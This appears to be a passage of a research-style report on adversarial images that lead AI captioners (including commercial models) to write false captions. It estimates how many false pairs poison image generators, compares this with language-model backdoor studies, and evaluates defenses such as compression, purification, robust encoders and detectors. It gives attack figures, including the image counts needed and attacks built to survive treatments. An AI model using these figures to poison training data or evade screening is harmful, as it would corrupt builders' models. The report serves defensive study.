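#### How much the threshold changes the rates

Yuan and colleagues scored their captions at several thresholds. The attacks ranked in the same order overall, but their success rates changed a lot with the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the success rate from 44.5% to 75.4% on GPT-5.4 and from 50.8% to 84.4% on Gemini 3 Flash.

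These figures and the average scores limit how many captions could have reached 0.9. The 1,000 captions from GPT-5.4 averaged 0.411, for a total of 411 points. The 445 captions above 0.5 account for at least 222.5 of those points, and the 309 between 0.3 and 0.5 for at least 92.7. That leaves at most 95.8 points. Raising a caption from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 0.4 points, so no more than 239 captions, or 24%, could have reached 0.9. The same calculation gives a maximum of 25% for Gemini 3 Flash and 44% for Claude Opus 4.6. The actual rates are almost certainly much lower, because the calculation assumes that every other caption had the lowest score in its range.

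The results for unsuccessful attacks show how often captions pass by chance. On the six standard closed models, four weak attacks scored 0% or 1% at the 0.5 threshold, so a score above 0.5 on those models is good evidence that an attack had an effect. At the 0.3 threshold, the same attacks scored up to 9%.

The same weak attacks scored higher on the open model Gemma-3-27B, "succeeding" 9% to 16% of the time at 0.5 and 54% to 68% at 0.3. Something about Gemma's captions, perhaps vague or repetitive wording, probably leads the judge to find similarities that the attacks didn't cause. Yuan and colleagues' own attack scored 28% on Gemma at 0.5, and up to half of that may have nothing to do with the altered pixels.

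Chance resemblance between the original and target pictures explains much less of the attacks' success. Jia and colleagues compared each pair with CLIP and found an average similarity of 0.475 for successful attacks on closed models and 0.466 for failed ones.

### Testing a closed captioner

A builder can test a closed captioner much like an open one, with a clean baseline and altered pictures saved as files, but can't use its weights to craft the attack. A test with only one surrogate encoder is nearly useless, because it would make almost any closed captioner look safe. Jia and colleagues have released their code, so anyone, including a builder, can use the strongest of these attacks.

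All the closed-model tests used prompts for short captions. Wang and colleagues set a limit of 20 words, and Jia and colleagues set a limit of 25. Many builders want longer captions, which have more room to mention the statue along with the cat. The published rates may therefore be too high or too low for a builder's own prompt, so the builder should test with that prompt.

A provider can also replace or update the model behind a service. Success on Claude rose by seven points between two neighboring versions, so the builder should record the model's exact name and the test date, and repeat the test after any change.

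### Microsoft's reply

Wu and colleagues told researchers at Microsoft and Google about the weakness and sent them sample pictures. Microsoft acknowledged the message and later replied that it judged the work to have no security impact. The paper doesn't give Microsoft's reasons and reports no assessment from Google.

Microsoft has a reasonable case. Companies usually reserve the term "security vulnerability" for flaws that let someone do something unauthorized, such as read another customer's files or take over a server. Here, someone sends Azure a picture and gets a bad caption back, which exposes no other customer's data and doesn't interrupt the service. Captioners make mistakes anyway, and a customer who trains a model on unchecked captions has accepted that risk.

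For the attack to cause harm, a builder also has to collect the altered pictures, caption them with Azure and keep enough of the false pairs. None of the generators in Wu and colleagues' survey is known to have used Azure for its captions. The weakness comes from how the encoders learn, so it has no simple patch, and classifying it as a security flaw wouldn't by itself lead to a repair.

Wu and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that machine captions have become standard training text for image generators, and that builders have too many to check by hand. The Azure and Vertex AI captioners are cheap and belong to cloud platforms where customers can train image generators, so using their captions as training text is an ordinary use of the product. When Wu and colleagues trained generators on captions from both services, the attack damaged those generators.

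The disagreement is mostly about whether Microsoft is responsible only for its own systems and its customers' data, or also for foreseeable uses of the captions. Its assessment is defensible under the narrower view but hard to reconcile with a 42% mislabel rate under the broader one, because an outsider can use the service to put false text into a customer's training data without access to the customer's account.

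A company that doesn't regard the problem as a security issue has little reason to warn customers about it or to announce when an update makes it better or worse. Builders who buy captions from such a company therefore have to do their own testing and filtering.

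## Estimating how many false pairs change the trained model

The harm from false captions depends on how many false pairs the model trains on and how many true examples of the same concept offset them. In one set of experiments by Wu and colleagues, 50 false pairs per concept made an image generator fail about four times in five. That generator was trained on a small dataset, and with a larger one, the same effect would probably take hundreds or thousands of false pairs per concept.

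### The training experiments

Wu and colleagues *fine-tuned* three existing generators (Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX), meaning they continued the models' training on a smaller set, here 12,500 image–caption pairs. They also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs. In each case they attacked 25 concepts at once. Each concept had 125 false pairs in the fine-tuning sets and 500 in the larger set, counting only pictures that had fooled the captioner.

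The *poison success rate* measures the damage as the share of generated images that don't show the requested concept. Ten images were generated for each attacked concept, and CLIP assigned each image to one of the 100 most common concepts in the dataset. If CLIP labels only one of the ten images requested as cows "cow", the rate for cows is 90%. The published figures average this rate over the 25 attacked concepts.

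For Stable Diffusion 2.1, they also varied the number of false pairs.

| False pairs per concept | Share of the training set, if it stayed at 12,500 pairs | Poison success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 25 | 5% | 58% |
| 50 | 10% | 82% |
| 75 | 15% | 87% |
| 100 | 20% | 89% |
| 125 | 25% | 95% |

The first 50 pairs caused most of the damage. Each rate comes from about 250 images, so the difference between 87% and 89% could easily be chance. The averages also don't show how the damage was spread across concepts, which matters to anyone worried about a particular one. At 25 pairs, half the concepts might have failed almost every time while the others rarely failed, or every concept might have failed about half the time.

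The next table compares the generators at the full dose. Its last column gives results for unaltered pictures with equally false captions added by hand.

| Generator | Training | Passes through the data | Captioner's false text | False text added by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Fine-tuned | 102 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | Fine-tuned | 51 | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | Fine-tuned | 26 | 99% | 100% |
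| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | From scratch | 5 | 97% | Not tested |

The attack worked about equally well on all four. With other captioners and the other image set, the rate for Stable Diffusion 2.1 ranged from 88% to 98%.

### Problems with the design

The fine-tuning set had 125 false pairs for each of 25 concepts, so 3,125 of its 12,500 pairs (25%) were false. Few outsiders could corrupt that much of a real collection. In the training run from scratch, 2.5% of the pairs were false, which is more realistic but still high for a web-scale set.

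Attacking so many concepts at once may also damage the generator overall. Shan and colleagues tested this on SDXL, using 100 Nightshade pictures per attacked concept. With 100 concepts under attack, the model's FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 28.5. With 250, it reached 39.6, and images of unattacked subjects were noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues don't report how often their poisoned generators failed on common concepts that weren't attacked. If the generators failed more often on those too, part of the 95% reflects general damage rather than a false link between "cow" and sunflowers.

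The effect of false pairs also depends on the number of passes the model makes through the training set. Stable Diffusion 2.1 trained for 5,000 steps with 256 pairs per step. That is 1.28 million presentations of 12,500 pairs, or about 102 per pair. Even the lowest dose, 25 pairs, amounted to some 2,560 presentations per concept. A builder who trains on a very large set may use each pair only a few times, and 25 false pairs would then be much less likely to change the model. The run from scratch suggests that an attack can still work with few passes, because it made only about five and reached 97%.

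That 97% has no baseline from a clean run of the same model. The 9% failure rate for an unpoisoned model comes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which had learned from a far larger set before fine-tuning. A generator trained from scratch on 500,000 pairs might draw many concepts badly even with clean data, and one whose images bore no relation to the request would fail about 99% of the time on a test with 100 labels. Shan and colleagues also trained a generator from scratch, on a million pairs, and the clean version drew the right concept more than 92% of the time. The smaller model might also have done well on clean data, but only a clean run would show how much of the 97% was due to poisoning.

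#### What counts as a failure

The poison success rate counts any image that CLIP assigns to a different concept, whether it shows a sunflower, a horse or a blur. Any of these would satisfy an artist, but for the shoe company from the earlier example, the rate is only an upper limit on the attack's success. Wu and colleagues observed that the wrong images often match the attacker's intended concept, but they don't say how often.

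The two counts can differ a lot, as an experiment with language models shows. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They used each model's yes-or-no answers to choose the capital from eight cards. Gemma-2-9B preferred the false capital in 98.6% of direct tests. In the card game, its accuracy was 26.4 percentage points lower than after matched training on true statements, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so more than half of the extra mistakes were other cities.

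CLIP can also miss damage. Shan and colleagues had 185 people rate generated images, and their ratings generally showed a higher attack success rate than CLIP's classifications did. Some images that CLIP classified as correct were incoherent, such as a dog with six legs. When the training set contained only 25 Nightshade pictures, participants considered 40% of the "correct" images usable.

### Comparing the captioner's errors with captions falsified by hand

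On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the captioner's false text did more damage than hand-falsified text in all six combinations of captioner and image set. The gap ranged from one to ten percentage points and averaged just under six, so the gap in the table above, 95% against 85%, is the largest.

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to training loss, which was higher for the altered pictures. A higher loss usually produces larger changes to a model's weights, so the generator would change more in the same number of steps. This is plausible, but some of the extra loss may come from the perturbation itself, since the generator also has to learn an unfamiliar pattern of faint noise. Learning the noise might make its images worse without strengthening the link between "cow" and sunflowers, and the poison success rate would include both effects. Training on pictures with hand-falsified captions and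 random noise of the same size would help separate them, but the paper reports no such test. The SDXL and FLUX results don't separate them either, because both models already failed 93% to 100% of the time with unaltered pictures, which left little room for a difference.

Whatever causes the gap, it is small enough that a builder can measure how much false text a generator tolerates without making any adversarial images. The builder can change captions in a private copy of the training data and train on several different amounts of false text. The result may be up to ten points too low for a model like Stable Diffusion 2.1. This test would be more informative than the published one if it attacked one concept at a time, kept the total number of pairs constant, and also counted failures on untouched concepts. The builder should also use the same number of passes over the data as in the real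 training run.

### Captions from Azure and Google

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two more copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on captions from the commercial services. They again used 125 false pairs per concept, but for four concepts instead of 25. The poison success rate was 82% with Microsoft Azure's captions and 73% with Google Vertex AI's.

These lower figures may be more useful. If the training set again held 12,500 pairs, the 500 false ones made up only 4% of it, so the attack seems to work even when far less than a quarter of the set is false. The captions were also less complete than those from the open captioners, which may be why the rates were lower.

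The gap between the two services could be due to chance. At ten images per concept, each figure would come from only 40 images. The Wilson interval given earlier would then be 68% to 91% for the 82% figure and 57% to 84% for the 73% figure.

### Why true examples of the concept matter

The number of false pairs needed to corrupt the word "cat" depends mainly on how many true pairs about cats are in the training set. A million extra landscapes would do little to protect the word, because they would add little information about cats, but more correctly captioned pictures of cats should help.

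Shan and colleagues use the term *concept sparsity* for the shortage of examples per concept. They counted words in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million image–text pairs, and found that more than 92% of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the texts. Texts with related words also help protect a concept, so including them gives a better guide to how hard it is to attack. "Sculpture" appears in 0.032% of the texts and "alien" in 0.0087%, a ratio of less than four. With closely related words included, the shares are 0.98% and 0.012%, a ratio of about 80. A builder who counts only exact words could therefore badly misjudge which concepts are vulnerable.

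A simple model predicts the effect of K true pairs and F false ones. If the generator reproduced its training data in proportion, a request for a cat would produce the wrong thing with probability

F / (F + K)

Shan and colleagues measured much higher failure rates than this formula gives. Their from-scratch training set had an average of 2,260 true pairs per concept, counting related words. For 500 added pairs with hand-falsified text, the formula gives a failure rate of 18%, but the rate measured with CLIP was 77%. For 1,000 false pairs, the formula gives 31%, and the measured rate was 92%. The formula would match these results only if each false pair counted as much as about 15 true ones in the first case and 26 in the second.

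Part of the explanation may be that the false pairs all teach the model the same thing. Shan and colleagues argue that ordinary pairs vary so much that their effects on the model's weights partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose consistent pictures and texts. The success measure also inflates the figures because it counts failures of any kind.

The number of Nightshade pictures needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the number of true pairs related to a concept, staying at about 2% of them in tests with 5,000 to 100,000 true pairs. Nightshade needed less than a fifth as many pictures as hand-falsified captions did. If the number of false captions needed also grows in proportion, it would be at least 10% of the true pairs, or 1,000 for a concept with 10,000. This estimate is rough and probably too low, since 1,000 false pairs in the from-scratch experiment equaled 44% of the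 true ones.

The table compares results from both groups by the number of false pairs for one concept and by their share of the training set.

| Experiment | False pairs | Training set | Share | Success, by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, fine-tuning | 125 | 12,500 | 1% | 95% |
| Shan and colleagues, updating a model | 750 | 100,000 | 0.75% | 85% |
| Shan and colleagues, updating a model | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | Over 90% |
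| Wu and colleagues, from scratch | 500 | 500,000 | 0.1% | 97% |
| Shan and colleagues, from scratch | 500 | 1 million | 0.05% | 77% |
| Shan and colleagues, from scratch | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% | 92% |

In both studies, models that had already learned the concept showed a success rate above 90% when false pairs made up 1% of the new data, although one study used eight times as many false pairs as the other. For models trained from scratch, 0.1% was enough in both. This suggests that the required number of false pairs grows with the training set, which makes sense if the number of true examples grows in proportion to the set. But the evidence is thin because the studies used different models, data and numbers of passes.

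When a builder updates an existing model, the true examples from its earlier training seem to protect it much less than one would expect. The models that Shan and colleagues updated had already trained on an average of 986,000 true pairs per concept, yet 1,000 false pairs in the update still pushed the failure rate past 90%. Clean data added later also repairs the damage slowly. After a model had trained on 500 Nightshade pictures, training it on another 200,000 randomly chosen clean pairs only lowered the attack's success rate to 84%.

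### Why the 250-document result doesn't carry over

A well-known result about language models seems to contradict this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 250 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents were not enough for a model of any size. In separate fine-tuning experiments, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

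These were backdoor attacks, and the trigger was a phrase that ordinary text almost never contains, so clean documents gave the model almost no conflicting examples of what should follow it. In a caption set, every ordinary caption about a cat contradicts the false ones. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker could corrupt "cat" in a set of any size with a few hundred false pairs.

Clean data can even make a backdoor more precise. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a 2026 paper on diluting poisoned data, the researchers combined poisoned examples that contained a trigger with 30,000 clean ones that didn't. The clean data removed the bad behavior from ordinary prompts but kept it on prompts with the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical account based on a very simple network. If the network can learn its own detector for the trigger, the trigger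 strength α that an attack needs depends on the poisoned share π of the data as

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

Without such learning, the exponent is −1/2. If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong with the learning and 100 times as strong without it. This helps explain how a backdoor can persist when the share is very small, but it depends on a signal that the clean data lacks.

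Even for backdoors, the number of poisoned examples needed isn't always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a trigger meant to change how the model uses software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data. Working backdoors became common at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than 250.

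Experiments on false facts without a trigger are a closer comparison. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training four language models on true and false statements about 52 subjects. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% false, the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. The true statements evidently weakened the effect of the false ones. However, the researchers kept the amount of training fixed, so more false statements always meant fewer true ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of false statements from the effect of their share.

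The 250-document result may be a better estimate for rare names. If a training set contains only a handful of captions about a new shoe brand or an obscure painter, few true pairs counteract the false ones, and the name works much like a trigger. No experiment on captioners has tested this. Nobody has yet run the full experiment on vision-language models that learn from a captioner's errors either, so it is also unknown how many false pairs it takes to change them.

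### From altered images to false pairs

The earlier formula for mixed captions multiplied the altered pictures in the training set by the mislabel rate m and the share p of machine captions used. If an attacker places n images on the web and the builder collects only a share c of them, the expected number of false pairs in one pass, before any filtering, is

n × c × m × p

At Azure's mislabel rate of 42%, an attacker would need an average of 50 / 0.42, or about 119, images to produce 50 false pairs, if the builder collects every image and uses only machine captions. For a 95% chance of at least 50 false pairs, the attacker would need roughly 140 images, assuming that they succeed or fail independently. With an open captioner and a mislabel rate of 91%, the average would be about 55 images.

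Fifty false pairs were enough for an 82% failure rate, but that was in a fine-tuning set of 12,500. For a model trained from scratch on a million pairs, 1,000 is a better target, judging by Shan and colleagues' results with hand-falsified captions. The table gives the number of images needed to reach each target at Azure's mislabel rate.

| Share of images collected | 50 pairs, machine captions only | 50 pairs, machine captions half the time | 1,000 pairs, machine captions only | 1,000 pairs, machine captions half the time |
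|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 119 | 238 | 2,380 | 4,760 |
| 50% | 238 | 476 | 4,760 | 9,520 |
| 10% | 1,190 | 2,380 | 23,800 | 47,600 |
| 1% | 11,900 | 23,800 | 238,000 | 476,000 |

The columns for mixed captions apply only if the original texts are true. They also show pairs per pass, so in a run with many passes, the model would still train on most of the false captions at some point, but half as often as without mixing.

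The share of images collected is the hardest number to estimate. Someone who buys an expired domain on a published image list may have nearly 100% of their images collected. An artist who posts pictures on a personal page can't know whether anyone will collect them, and Shan and colleagues expect that a large portion of released images never reaches a training set. An attacker who tests images on the captioner first can leave out the ones that fail. At a 10% collection rate, this cuts the number they need to place from 1,190 to 500.

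The altered images also have to target the same concept. Thousands of artists who each choose their own concept could add far more altered images to a training set than one saboteur and still do less harm to any single concept, though they might degrade the model as a whole.

A builder can also start from the number of pictures that one outside source supplies and estimate how many false captions they could produce. If a single website provides 2,000 pictures and its owner altered all of them, a captioner with Azure's mislabel rate would write about 840 false captions. That would probably ruin what the model learns about the attacked concept if the concept had only 2,260 true pairs, so the builder might cap the number of pictures from that site. The same 840 would fall well short of the 10% estimated above if the concept had 100,000 true pairs.

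## Cleaning or screening images before they are captioned

A builder can reduce the number of false captions by changing what the captioner receives. The usual way is to make a treated copy of each image, for instance a compressed one, caption the copy, and pair the caption with the original. The trained model still learns from the original at full quality. (As explained earlier, this suits image generators but can backfire on a vision-language model that shares the captioner's encoder.)

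Image treatments that take little compute work very well unless the attacker expected them, in which case they work badly. The stronger defenses have better results, but most of those results come from tests that didn't include an attack designed to get past the defense.

### Compression, blur and noise

An adversarial image depends on many tiny pixel changes that work together. Ordinary image processing can disturb them while leaving the statue recognizable.

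JPEG compression cuts a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. Blur replaces each pixel value with an average of its neighbors. If an alteration randomly raises or lowers nine neighboring values by 16, averaging them leaves a typical change of 16/√9, or about 5. The statue's outline hardly changes, because neighboring pixels in it mostly have similar values already.

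Adding noise leaves the adversarial alteration in place and puts random changes on top of it. By the rough calculation given earlier, random noise affects an encoder's features far less than a deliberate change of the same size, so adding noise should be the weakest of these treatments.

Wu and colleagues tested all three with CogVLM as the captioner, Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the trained model, and the four easily attacked concept pairs from their black-box tests. The "prepared" columns give the results for attackers who had prepared for JPEG compression.

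| Treatment | Mislabel rate, unprepared | Mislabel rate, prepared | Poison success rate, unprepared | Poison success rate, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

The rates also rose for blur and noise, which the attacker had not prepared for. Wu and colleagues think this is because the treatments are similar. Switching from one simple treatment to another would therefore give a builder only partial protection.

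The poison success rates are close to those expected from the earlier dose experiments. Assuming the attacker supplied 125 altered pictures per concept, noise left about 32 false captions in the unprepared case, and the generator failed 58% of the time. In the dose experiments, 25 false pairs also gave 58%. In the prepared case, blur left about 52 false captions and the generator failed 76% of the time, against 82% for 50 pairs in the dose experiments. A builder can therefore estimate how well a treatment works from the mislabel rate, without training a generator each time. Halving the number of false captions may achieve little if the remaining ones are still enough to poison the generator.

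Wu and colleagues didn't design their black-box images to withstand these treatments, but 83% still produced the intended false caption after blur, 77% after JPEG compression and 70% after noise. The paper doesn't name the captioner used in this test. These rates are well above the 42% and 45% that untreated images reached on Azure and Vertex AI, so they probably come from an open captioner or from images already known to work. Wu and colleagues think the search method that helps these images fool unfamiliar captioners also helps them withstand image processing.

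An attacker who doesn't know which captioner the builder uses has to prepare images using many encoders, which may also make the images resistant to JPEG compression. Treatments that take little compute, such as JPEG compression, may therefore be less effective.

### Purification with a diffusion model

*Diffusion-based purification*, or DiffPure, partly destroys a picture and generates it again. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The method starts by adding a large amount of noise:

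y = √s × (x + δ) + √(1 − s) × n

Here x is the original picture, δ the alteration, n random noise, and s a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the picture remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps.

Suppose s is 0.8 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. A change of 16 out of 255 is about 0.125 on this scale and shrinks to 0.11, while the noise has a typical size of 0.45. The change is unlikely to survive noise four times as large. The outline of a statue survives because it extends over thousands of pixels. Small details such as an inscription may be lost, and the model then replaces them with plausible ones.

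Wu and colleagues used DiffPure to purify images that the attacker had designed to withstand JPEG compression, and the mislabel rate fell to 1.7%. They didn't test images designed to withstand DiffPure. The 1.7% is therefore comparable to the 0% that JPEG compression achieved when the attacker hadn't planned for it, and is little evidence of how well DiffPure would work against images designed to withstand it.

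Purification greatly reduced caption quality. Captions written from purified copies of ordinary pictures had an average CLIP score of 0.24 against the originals, instead of 0.31. More than a quarter of the training set would fall below the usual cut-off of 0.2, and the builder would lose those pairs. In this form, the defense also damaged the image generator even when there was no attack. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 unaltered pictures with captions from purified copies. When they prompted the resulting model for two small birds on rocks by the sea, it drew no birds.

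The method was also slow, taking more than 26 days to purify 50,000 images on one Nvidia TITAN RTX, a graphics card from 2018. That is about 45 seconds per image, or 520 days for a million images on the same card. Share-Captioner needed only about three seconds per image to write the captions for ShareGPT4V, though on a faster card. Newer hardware would shorten the purification too, so the 520-day figure is specific to this setup.

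The loss of quality may also depend on the setup. Wu and colleagues used the largest model supplied by DiffPure's developers, which was trained on ImageNet photographs. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that DiffPure gave significantly better results with a newer model, Stable Diffusion XL. They got even better results by adding noise to a picture and then running it through an upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures, which had been trained to handle noisy ones.

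However, they aimed to remove the protective alterations that artists add to their work, and they measured how well a generator could then copy the artist's style. Those results don't show whether a newer purifier also preserves what a captioner needs. A builder could test this by captioning a few hundred ordinary pictures before and after purification and comparing the CLIP scores.

### Encoders trained to resist alteration

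Instead of treating the images, a builder can replace the captioner's vision encoder with one that reacts less to small pixel changes. The standard method is *adversarial training*, which means attacking the encoder repeatedly during training and correcting it each time. Schlarmann and colleagues used it in 2024 to produce FARE, a resistant version of CLIP's vision encoder. In outline, training minimizes

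max over |δ| ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. For each picture x, a search finds the small change δ that shifts the new encoder's features the most. Training then pulls those features back toward the ones that the original encoder gives for the unaltered picture. Because the new encoder imitates the old one, a builder can put it into an existing captioner such as LLaVA.

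In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) compared FARE with their own defense. They captioned 1,000 COCO photographs with LLaVA and used a text-comparison model to measure how similar each caption was to one written by a person.

| Defense | No attack | MF-ii | MixAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.722 | 0.268 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| FARE | 0.672 | 0.570 | 0.586 | 0.517 |
| VALD | 0.723 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.673 |

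The MF-ii column is the most relevant to poisoning because Wu and colleagues' basic attack uses the same method. FARE recovered about two-thirds of the similarity lost to MF-ii and roughly half of that lost to the other two attacks. It also made captions of ordinary images worse, lowering their score from 0.722 to 0.672.

These figures come from the paper on a rival defense, and the test conditions put FARE at a disadvantage because it was trained on changes of up to 4 out of 255, whereas the attacks in the table used 16. At 8 out of 255, FARE scored between 0.617 and 0.671, close to its score on ordinary pictures. However, Kadvil and colleagues don't say whether they recalculated the white-box attacks for FARE's encoder. If they used images prepared on the original CLIP encoder, an attacker with FARE's weights could probably do better.

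A resistant encoder adds almost no computation per caption, which is a big advantage in a dataset of millions of images. But the dataset's builder needs the captioner's weights to install one, so this isn't an option with Azure or GPT-5.4.

### Detectors that compare treated copies

VALD exploits the fragility of adversarial images. An ordinary photograph of a statue should have nearly the same features after slight cropping or compression, while an altered one may change from a cat back into a statue. Kadvil and colleagues make ten treated copies of each picture by cropping, masking some of the pixels, blurring or compressing it, and calculate

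(1/10) × Σₖ sim(z(x), z(Tₖ(x)))

Here z(x) stands for the picture's features, Tₖ(x) for the kth copy, and sim for the similarity between them. If the average reaches a threshold, the picture counts as clean and gets a normal caption. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of clean pictures fail.

For each picture that fails, the captioner describes the picture and its ten copies. If the eleven captions roughly agree, the picture's own caption is kept. Otherwise, a language model merges them, keeping the details that most of them share. In one example, the caption for the altered picture described a coconut beauty product, while the captions for the copies described a wooden bench in a snowy park. The merged caption described the bench and the snow, and left out a bird that only a few captions mentioned.

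VALD caught between 91% and 99.9% of altered images, depending on the attack and on which of three captioners Kadvil and colleagues used. It wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of clean ones. That sounds low, but a false-alarm rate has to be read against the number of altered images in the set. If a share q of the images is altered, the detector catches a share r of those, and it flags a share f of the clean ones, then the share of flagged images that really are altered is

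r × q / (r × q + f × (1 − q))

Kadvil and colleagues tested a set in which 5% of the images were altered, and about 57% of the images flagged were altered ones. A real training set would probably contain a far smaller share of altered images. If 1,000 images in a million were altered, and screening flagged nearly all of them along with 4% of the clean images, it would flag about 41,000 images, of which only about 2% would be altered.

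A false alarm does little harm here, because the builder can keep the picture. When Kadvil and colleagues merged captions for every clean picture, the captions became slightly more similar to the human ones. The result may differ for builders who want long captions. COCO's human captions are short, so the test doesn't penalize a merged caption for omitting a true detail that only one of the eleven captions mentioned.

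Screening adds a modest amount of computing time. Captioning an image took 1.8 seconds without screening, 1.9 seconds if the image passed the feature comparison, and 22.9 seconds if it went through every stage. In a set with almost no altered images, the average is about 2.9 seconds, which adds about 13 days on one card for a million images. A builder who prefers purification could use the feature comparison to choose which images need it. At Wu and colleagues' speed, purifying only the 5% that fail would take 26 days for a set of a million images, compared with 520 days for purifying them all, and only the purified images would get poorer captions.

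A detector has to be calibrated on the kind of pictures it will screen. When Kadvil and colleagues applied the threshold from COCO to another collection of photographs, the detector wrongly flagged more of the clean ones.

#### An alteration that isn't fragile

VALD's weak point is its assumption that treating an altered image disrupts the alteration. If the alteration survives every treatment, the treated copies have the same false features as the original, so the image passes the comparison. Even if the image failed the comparison, all eleven captions might describe the cat, and the merged caption would too.

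M-Attack uses cropping while it prepares an image, which may explain why cropping alone failed as a defense against it. When Kadvil and colleagues limited their defense to cropped copies, it scored 0.359, compared with 0.360 with no defense. Blurred copies alone scored 0.707. The mixture of treatments scored 0.673, so an attacker who prepares for one treatment doesn't defeat the others.

But Kadvil and colleagues didn't test an attack prepared for the whole mixture. An obvious test would use the black-box images that kept fooling a captioner after both blur and JPEG compression, because they seem to have the property that VALD assumes altered images lack. Until then, the 91% to 99.9% applies to attackers who don't know about the detector.

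### Detectors that read the model's internal features

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduced SAEgis, which detects altered images without needing treated copies. It adds a *sparse autoencoder* to a vision-language model. This small network learns to rewrite the model's internal features as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, here 64 out of 32,768. The researchers trained it on 500,000 images, then compared 800 clean pictures with 100 altered ones to find the 256 entries that responded most strongly to alterations. SAEgis flags any new picture that activates too many of those entries. The researchers set the threshold using only clean pictures, aiming for false alarms on 2% of them.

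The best version combined readings from three places in the model, two early in the vision encoder and one in the connecting layer. The tests covered M-Attack, the newer FOA-Attack, and SSA-CWA. Wu and colleagues also used SSA-CWA's search method for their black-box images. Each test used 100 clean and 100 altered pictures. The false alarms below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

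| Test | Altered images caught | Clean images flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of picture, same attack | 91–100% | 0–5 |
| Different kind of picture, same attack | 90–100% | 1–22 |
| Same kind of picture, newer attack | 90–99% | 0–2 |

The detector performed only slightly worse when the attack changed, which is encouraging because a builder can't know which attack to expect. It did worse when the kind of image changed, and worst when it was set up with medical images and used on general ones. A false-alarm rate of 22% would mean 220,000 false alarms in a set of a million images. SAEgis doesn't repair captions, so the builder would have to discard the flagged images, inspect them or caption them another way.

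Even the good results are imprecise. If 2 of 100 clean pictures fail, the Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 7%. A builder who screens millions of images should measure that rate on several thousand of their own.

The SAEgis paper reports no attack designed to avoid activating the 256 entries. An attacker who tried this would need to know or guess which model the builder uses for detection. The builder could keep that model private, since it can differ from the captioner.

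### Who has the last move

An attacker must alter a picture before publishing it, while a builder can download the picture, wait, and then choose the captioner and the treatment. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that this order gives the builder the decisive advantage. They studied Fawkes and LowKey, tools that people use to alter their photographs before posting them, so that a face-recognition model trained on the photographs will later fail to recognize those people.

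The company that trains the model can wait for a better one or train its current model to ignore the alterations. The strongest version of Fawkes fooled the model it was designed for every time but failed against two newer ones, and LowKey failed against a recognition model built from CLIP. To train its current model, the company can run the public tool on other people's photographs and use the results as training data. Before such training, the model misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time. Afterward it did no worse on them than on anyone else. Updating Fawkes didn't help people who had already posted photographs altered with the old version, because they couldn't take those photographs back.

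Hönig and colleagues reached the same conclusion about art. They asked people to compare imitations based on art protected by Glaze or one of two similar tools with imitations based on unprotected art. When the researchers used their best method for removing the protection, people preferred the imitation based on protected art more than 40% of the time at the median for each tool, where 50% would mean no difference. Glaze's developers released a version that resists these methods, but it doesn't protect pictures that artists had already published.

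Wu and colleagues expect attacks and defenses to keep changing in response to each other, with each new defense costing the builder money and lowering caption quality. That may be enough for artists, since even a temporary deterrent can make scraped pictures more expensive to use. The builder has to treat every picture because nobody knows which ones are altered.

The strength of this reply depends on the defense. At Azure's 2025 price, replacing the captioner and recaptioning a million images would cost only $600, and the new captions may well be better. Purification is a better example for Wu and colleagues, mainly because the lost captions would remove a quarter of the training pairs, a loss that a large company would notice. The expense would matter little to such a company. If a card like theirs rented for 50 cents an hour (an assumed price), purifying a million images would cost about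 $6,200.

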